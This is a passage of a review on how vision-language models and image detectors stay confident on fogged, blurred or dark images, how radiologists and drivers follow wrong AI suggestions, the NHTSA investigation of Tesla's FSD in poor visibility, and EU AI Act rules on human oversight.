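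Fauzan and Surya used an estimated distance for each part of the scene to add fog that reduced visibility in eight steps, from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. Visibility means the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. The models' accuracy was halfway between its level on clean images and chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At 1.95 metres, where an object 3 metres away keeps only about 0.2% of its contrast, four of the five models were at chance after being confident on clean images. Their average internal confidence was still between 0.68 and 0.84, and their average stated confidence was between 0.61 and 1.00. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, but its internal confidence followed its accuracy.

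Fauzan and Surya call the gap between the loss of accuracy and the loss of confidence a blind spot. They define its width as

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware),

where V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance, and V_aware is the visibility at which confidence has done the same. For the four confident models W was at least 0.79, which means that visibility had to fall by at least another factor of 6.2. The true factor could be much larger, because 6.2 is simply 12.1 metres, the lower end of the accuracy range, divided by the 1.95 metres at which the test stopped. The distances in metres depend on an unverified estimate of depth, but an error that scaled every depth equally would leave W unchanged.

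Declining to answer worked much better. When Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models' use of it rose slightly before their accuracy collapsed, with W between −0.21 and −0.06. With the plainer option "I don't know", one model's use of it lagged behind its loss of accuracy, with W up to 0.18. The first option also hints that the image may be unclear, much as DriveBench's questions did when they named the corruption. In both cases, the models expressed little doubt without such a hint.

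Ordinary benchmark fog may be too thin to reveal this problem. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the five severities of ImageNet-C fog correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At those visibilities, their models stayed within 5 points of their accuracy on clean images. But the objects in their images filled at least 3% of the frame, and a distant pedestrian would disappear in thinner fog.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence under less extreme conditions. The test used about 100 food photographs, four possible answers and six degradations at three severities. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The second model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence score in only one of five pilot attempts with its best prompt.

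Qwen2-VL-2B's internal confidence was much more informative than its stated confidence. Under the strongest glare, its error-detection AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. Under the strongest motion blur, it was 0.96, compared with 0.57. The model gave only about 13 wrong answers under glare and 7 under blur. Ferdous considers the difference statistically robust in four other conditions, but the model was 99% accurate in at least three of them. With about 100 photographs, that means one wrong answer per condition, and resampling the same answers can't show how the model would rank other errors.

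In severe darkness, the models' internal confidence was a poor indicator of their errors. When Ferdous cut brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its internal confidence fell by only about 6 points and its stated confidence by 3. The error-detection AUC of its internal confidence was 0.62, with a confidence interval that included 0.5. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence was no better at detecting errors than Qwen2-VL-2B's.

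Ferdous tried to correct the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which uses one constant to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. A constant fitted to clean photographs cut the calibration error in most conditions but raised it from 65 to 76 points in severe darkness. The model was nearly always right on the clean photographs, so the fitted constant made it more confident, even on dark images, where its confidence should have been lowered.

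Larger proprietary models may have the same weakness. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which three older models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, stayed overconfident under noise, blur and compression. Calibration error grew as the degradation worsened, and models that refused more questions were better calibrated.

### Calibration on driving questions

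Mammen and colleagues measured the calibration of newer models on driving questions. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered the accuracy of the three general models by 7 to 13 points and raised their calibration errors by about 9 to 14 points.

Adding a model's published accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. This works if the model is overconfident in every group of answers, because its calibration error then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The table shows the estimates for clean images and glare.

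| NuScenes-QA-mini | Calibration error, clean → glare | Estimated confidence, clean → glare | Error-detection AUC, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5 → 63.4 points | 92% → 93% | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 54.7 → 63.3 points | 93% → 93% | 0.64 → 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.5 → 40.4 points | 74% → 78% | 0.65 → 0.52 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 19.1 → 21.9 points | 69% → 67% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
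| DriveFusionQA-4B | 23.8 → 22.0 points | 59% → 58% | 0.62 → 0.55 |

On this estimate, the general models were at least as confident under glare as on clean images. Qwen3.5-9B answered 42% of the clean questions correctly with an average confidence of about 92%, so its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy even without degradation.

Alpamayo-1.5-10B, which is tuned for driving, came closer to adjusting its confidence. With lens occlusion, its estimated confidence fell from 69% to 64% while its accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. Mammen and colleagues also calculated a separate uncertainty score, which also takes account of how much the relevant parts of the image contribute to the answer. But this score was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, with an error-detection AUC of only 0.52 on clean images.

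On the driving-theory questions in DrivingVQA, corruption hardly changed accuracy, so there was little reason for the models' confidence to fall. Even with clean images, no model usefully indicated which of its answers were wrong. The error-detection AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 for every model in every condition.

### MedQ-Deg's "Dunning-Kruger" effect

For medical images, Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question ten times, with random variation in its output. They turned the spread of answers into a score:

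C = 1 − H / log K,

where K is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree and reaches log K when they are spread evenly over the options. With four options, ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, a split of nine to one gives 0.77, and an even split between two options gives 0.5. Calibration Shift is the average of C over all questions minus the model's accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence.

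The shift was positive for all forty models, on clean images and at both severities of degradation, and it was larger at the stronger severity than on clean images. At that severity, less accurate models generally had larger shifts. Liu and colleagues call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the claim that people with little ability overestimate it.

The gap between confidence and accuracy probably grew only modestly. The models' average accuracy fell by 1.2 points at the milder severity and 5.8 at the stronger one. If confidence had stayed constant, the average gap would have grown by those amounts. It could have grown by more only if the models had become more consistent on the worse images.

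The formal definition of the effect also doesn't require a growing gap. A model meets it if its accuracy falls from clean images to the stronger severity while its Calibration Shift rises or stays the same, as is the case for all three of these invented models.

| Invented model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence doesn't move | 80% → 80% | 66% → 60% | 14 → 20 points |
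| Confidence falls as much as accuracy | 80% → 74% | 66% → 60% | 14 → 14 points |
| Underconfident throughout | 50% → 45% | 66% → 60% | −16 → −15 points |

The second model lowers its confidence by exactly the right amount, and the third is never overconfident. The reported results are stronger evidence than the definition requires, because the shifts were positive and grew.

The comparison between models has a different weakness, because Calibration Shift is confidence minus accuracy. Among models with similar confidence, the less accurate ones will therefore have larger shifts. Two models with 80% confidence and accuracies of 70% and 50% have shifts of 10 and 30 points. Such a difference shows that confidence is a bad guide to which model is better, but it isn't evidence that weak models have a special bias.

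Agreement between repeated answers also differs from the confidence a user sees. A model that answered "no abnormality" to everything would have a confidence of 1, even if it would express doubt when asked. MedQ-Deg's prompt required a single letter with no explanation, so the models could not mention the poor image or decline to answer. Calibration Shift is therefore best read as a measure of how stable the answers are. The scale probably did not create the apparent overconfidence, because with four options C never exceeds the share of the ten votes that went to the most common answer.

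### Predicting the loss in advance

A model could also warn users before it answers any questions, by predicting how much a type of degradation will reduce its accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested this with 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They showed each model three example questions with images at one level of degradation and asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They repeated this for lower resolution, blur, compression, occlusion and noise, and compared the predicted drop in accuracy with the actual drop.

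Kim and Moon compared each model's forecast of its own drop with a reference, the average actual drop of the other open models, which contains no information about the model in question. In every condition, the reference predicted nearly every model's drop better than the model's own forecast did. For the four degradations other than resolution, the open models' forecasts were on average 15 points further from the truth than the reference. Those of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further.

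Of the 25 open models tested, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and 23 predicted the same for occlusion. Most predicted too large a fall, often to zero, whereas their actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. A forecast of zero may correctly reflect how little a model can see in a badly blurred image but fail to allow for lucky guesses. By contrast, GLM-4.6V-Flash underestimated how much accuracy it would lose on charts at lower resolution.

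These errors affect practical choices. Kim and Moon had models choose the cheapest low-resolution or compressed image that kept their loss of accuracy within a given limit. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 levels away from the best one, while choices based on other models' average losses were 0.8 levels away. Training three of the models to predict their own accuracy reduced their error from 1.7 levels to 1.0, but training them on the losses of a dissimilar model reduced it almost as much, to 1.2. Most of what they learned was therefore about degraded images in general.

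The probability a model assigned to its answers held some information that its stated forecasts lacked. After Kim and Moon removed what other models' results could predict, this probability had a weak correlation of 0.23 with the model's own loss at lower resolution. For the stated forecasts, the correlation was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. This fits the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, whose internal confidence was more useful than its stated confidence until the image became too dark to read.

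### Scores from specialist networks

A specialist network outputs only boxes, labels and scores, so it can't describe the fog to users. When fog obscures a pedestrian, the score may drop to reflect the weaker evidence, but if it falls below the threshold, the output looks the same as it would for an empty street.

YOLO11m missed many more pedestrians at night than in clear weather, and its output did not indicate the extra misses. The boxes it did draw at night were about as reliable as those it drew in clear weather.

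A low score from a mammogram classifier is similarly ambiguous. A score of 0.5 means that the prediction is uncertain, while 0.05 means that cancer is predicted to be very unlikely. If blur hides a lesion and the score falls from 0.3 to 0.05, the prediction has become more confident on worse evidence. Makino and colleagues found that, for soft tissue lesions, blur lowered the scores of networks trained on sharp images and made malignant cases harder to separate from others. Some of those lower scores may reflect more confident predictions of no cancer rather than greater uncertainty.

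An uncertainty estimate is a separate number meant to resolve this ambiguity. One common method is to train several networks and measure how much their scores differ for the same image. If one gives 0.1 and another 0.8, the average of 0.45 hides a disagreement that a radiologist would want to see. However, networks trained on the same clean images may all make the same mistake in fog. Ferdous cites 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues showing that uncertainty estimates get worse when test images differ from training images. A hospital or carmaker therefore can't rely on an estimate checked only on clean images.

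### Radiologists and drivers

Radiologists can reject a poor image, but that differs from judging how likely a diagnosis is to be wrong. In the study by Verboom and colleagues, radiologists' AUC was the same on mammograms of unacceptable quality as on standard ones. Radiologists may therefore reject some images that they could still read, although a test with only 80 mammograms could have missed a small drop in AUC.

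The radiologists in Verboom's study also gave each mammogram a probability of malignancy. These probabilities could be used to check the radiologists' calibration, but the published AUC measures only how well they ranked the cases.

There is even less evidence about drivers, because DriveBench recorded only which option people chose, not how confident they were. When people scored 33% on perception questions in fog, some may have known they were guessing, while others may have been sure of a wrong answer.

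Drivers could easily overestimate what they can see, for two reasons. A driver who fails to notice a pedestrian in dark clothes usually doesn't find out unless there is a near miss. Road signs and lane markings also reflect headlights at night, which may make drivers think they can spot people more easily than they can. None of the studies above tested either explanation. An experiment could do so by asking drivers how far away they expect to see a pedestrian in a given fog and then measuring the actual distance. The difference in metres would be a human blind spot to compare with the models'.

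## What shared and unshared errors mean for human oversight

A person who checks a machine's answers can correct only the errors they don't also make, but those errors are harder for them to predict than shared ones. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian who is plainly visible through thin fog. The driver can brake, but has little reason to expect the miss, because the street is easy to see. In thick fog, both may miss the pedestrian. The driver can foresee that danger and slow down, but won't notice the error when it happens.

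### How often both are wrong

If a person and a model answer separately, their error rates e₁ and e₂ and their error consistency κ determine how often both are wrong:

both wrong = e₁e₂ + κ(e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂) / 2

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that κ measures. If each is wrong on 10% of images and κ is 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6% of images (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046). The table gives invented examples for yes-or-no questions.

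| Accuracy of each (invented) | κ | Both wrong | Model's errors that the person also makes | Images on which they disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1% | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% | 11% | 5% |
| 70% | 0 | 9% | 30% | 42% | 16% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 17.4% | 58% | 25% | 23% |

Suppose both members of the pair are 90% accurate on clear frames and 70% accurate in fog. Fog makes shared errors nine times as common if their errors are independent, and nearly four times as common if κ is 0.4. Someone who tested the pair only on clear frames and assumed independent errors would expect both to be wrong on 1% of images, but in fog the figure could be 17.4%.

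A low κ has a drawback too. With independent errors, the person and the model disagree on 42% of the foggy frames, and because they are equally accurate, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is right. Someone has to look at the frame again, and in a moving car there may not be time.

### Once the person has seen the answer

The formula no longer holds when the person sees the model's answer before choosing their own, because the person's errors then depend on the model's. People tend to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. In the first row of the table, the person would correct the model on 9% of images. If they adopt the model's wrong answer on half of those, both are wrong on 5.5% of images instead of 1%, a larger increase than raising κ to 0.4 causes.

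In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a simulated AI, which the radiologists believed was a real new product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

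| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. They include no readings without a suggestion, so the gap may reflect some help from the right suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones. The order of the suggestions could easily occur in practice. A system might work well through weeks of clear weather, or on a hospital's best scanner, and users might come to trust it before it is given poor images.

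AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, which marks suspicious regions and gives each a score out of 100. Of the 14 cancers the tool missed, readers caught a median of 71% unaided but only 39% with the tool.

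Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had left unmarked, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, each lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are probably too small to explain a 32-point fall. The readers may have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool hadn't marked them.

On 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, by contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool put three marks on one normal mammogram, with scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly chose to recall that case without the tool, but only two did so with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. The study was a pilot in which 28 of the 60 cases had a wrong suggestion, probably far more than a clinic would see. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so the order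 may have influenced the results.

This finding matters for driving because a detector that misses a pedestrian draws no box around them. If drivers respond to a missing box as these readers responded to a missing mark, they will look less carefully where the detector has failed.

The evidence on whether experience protects people from following AI errors is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times either way, but if the experience groups were equal in size, there were only three such readers. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists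 rated fewer than half of the cases correctly after a wrong suggestion.

Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

People sometimes have good reason to change their answer to match the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Those residents may have become surer of a diagnosis without learning anything more from the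 image.

People can also trust a system too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. It also notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether a person and an AI tool reliably catch each other's mistakes.

Dratsch suggests several remedies in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing a probability helps only if it falls when the answer is likely to be wrong, but many multimodal models stay confident on images they can no longer read. None of these experiments appears to have used degraded images. People who can hardly see an image might rely more on the system's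 suggestion, or they might distrust the system because they know the image is poor.

### Which safeguard suits which failure

The right safeguard depends on which models or human experts can no longer detect the evidence in the degraded image. The three cases below call for different safeguards, none of which the experiments above tested.

**When the person still reads the image well and the network does not,** the person can correct the network's errors, provided that they don't adopt its answer first. For example, blurring soft tissue lesions harmed networks' performance but hardly affected radiologists'. The person should therefore read the image and record their answer before seeing the network's. If readers in Chen's study had kept to their unaided answers, they would have caught about 71% of the cancers that the tool missed.

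This safeguard saves no reading time, and the clinic still needs a rule for disagreements. It could recall every patient whom either observer flags. But if each observer wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent, the clinic would recall 19% of healthy patients. A third reader would prevent some of those recalls but add work. The safeguard also suits scans better than driving, because a driver can't record an answer for every frame. The closest equivalent for a driver is to keep watching the road and treat the display as a second opinion.

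Strong blur can hide malignant microcalcifications from both radiologists and networks. Both are then likely to report nothing suspicious, and their agreement looks reassuring. In the invented example with a κ of 0.4, 5% of agreed answers are wrong when each is 90% accurate, and 23% are wrong when each is 70% accurate. The answers alone don't show which figure applies, and a second radiologist would see the same blurred image.

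A separate quality check helps here by testing the image before a human or a network interprets it. If the image is too degraded, a hospital can repeat the mammogram, and a car can slow down. The check should measure blur, noise or contrast directly, because neither the human's confidence nor the network's reliably shows what the image has lost. Radiologists have rejected simulated mammograms on which their own performance held steady, so a threshold based on their preferences could cause unnecessary repeats, each with another dose of X-rays. If the threshold is based on their performance instead, the check could let through images that a network can't read.

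**The person cannot make out the image, but the model still answers fluently.** Automation bias can have the most effect here, because the person has no reading of their own to compare with the model's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. A model can also give a plausible answer without the image, as Qwen2-VL-72B did in DriveBench.

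Here the system should have to refuse to answer. A developer could require this at any severity where the model hasn't clearly beaten its no-image score in testing. The rule would still allow answers from a model that can use evidence people can't see, as some networks trained on distorted photographs apparently do. But it would make GPT-4o refuse DriveBench's perception questions even in clear weather, because the model did no better on them with clean frames than with a black image.

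A model's refusal to answer shouldn't depend on its stated confidence, which can stay high in thick fog. An explicit option to decline worked better than stated confidence for the small models that Fauzan and Surya tested. In a car, a refusal must also lead to a safe action. Handing control to the driver doesn't help if the driver can't see either, so the car should already be slowing down.

### Sending uncertain mammograms to radiologists

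A hospital can also use a network to select which images a person needs to read. Sarah Verboom's team in Nijmegen, which also tested commercial systems on degraded mammograms, tried this on past exams from the Dutch screening programme. For each exam, the network gives a probability of malignancy and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the network's result is used, and radiologists read the remaining exams.

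The strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). MedImaging's *AI hybrid strategy improves mammogram interpretation* reports that the data contained 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, with 332 cancers detected at screening and 34 that appeared between screenings. The researchers set the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the other. The strategy detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 exams. If the two parts were about equal, the test included around 137 detected cancers, so a difference of a few cancers would be hard to notice.

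*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that on exams where the network's estimated uncertainty was low, it separated cancers from other cases nearly as well as two radiologists reading the same exam. The uncertainty estimate was therefore useful for choosing which exams to automate, although radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the exams.

The network's uncertainty was less useful for finding exams on which people would do better. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the network was uncertain about. The network and the radiologists therefore shared some errors, and the radiologists received exams that were harder than average. This isn't a reason to reject the strategy, since somebody has to read the hard exams, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a radiologist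 will read them correctly.

The researchers applied the strategy retrospectively, so the result doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew the network had been uncertain about every exam they were reading. They might read more carefully or recall more women.

The strategy also depends on the network being uncertain when it should be. If blur hides a mass and the network becomes more certain that nothing is there, no radiologist will read the exam, even though this is the kind of error a radiologist could most easily correct. The published results don't separate exams by image quality, so it is unclear how often this happens. A separate check of image quality before the network reads the exam would reduce the risk.

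### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

A driver supervising a driver-assistance system has much less time to catch an error than someone checking a mammogram. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects when its cameras have a poor view and warns the driver in time. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. The investigation is more relevant to oversight than to the accuracy comparisons, because FSD is neither a multimodal model that answers questions nor a plain detector.

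In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system meant to detect poor visibility, which is a form of separate quality check. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and closed it on 18 March 2026. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash.

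Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

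A driver can do little after a late alert. At 100 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in two seconds, so a driver who needs that long to look up, understand the problem and start braking can't avoid a stationary car 50 metres away.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, in which it examines a possible defect more closely before deciding whether to seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 requests in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). The letter says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that poor visibility had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene.

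According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks Tesla what studies supported this change. A quieter alert could be reasonable if drivers were ignoring frequent false alarms, but drivers can also miss it more easily. The agency also asks how often the detection system is right and wrong, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

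NHTSA also asks whether 15 public statements, including one by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", suggest that the system is more capable than it is. If drivers believe such statements, they have less reason to pay extra attention to the road when the cameras' view is worst.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which covers events up to October 2026, lists no outcome for the engineering analysis. No recall or closure has been reported since.

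The documents don't record how well the nine drivers could see. In low sun, a driver with a visor may see a car that the cameras no longer detect, while in thick dust both the driver and the cameras may miss it. An early alert would help in both cases, but in thick dust the car would also have to slow down. The nine crashes also can't show whether FSD is more dangerous than a person driving alone in the same conditions, because NHTSA gives no crash rate for either.

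### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about human oversight, which applies to the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, whoever supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
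- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, and stop the system

The article does not require any particular safeguard, such as an independent first reading. But it would be hard to argue that a radiologist understands a system's limitations if nobody has told them how much accuracy it loses on blurred mammograms.

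Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the high-risk rules, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Software that reads mammograms is normally a medical device, so the later date probably applies. The original Act left road vehicles largely to separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 may never apply directly to driver assistance.

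A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the rule places too much weight on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinicians knew the system was unreliable and followed its wrong advice anyway, which is another reason to doubt such a duty.
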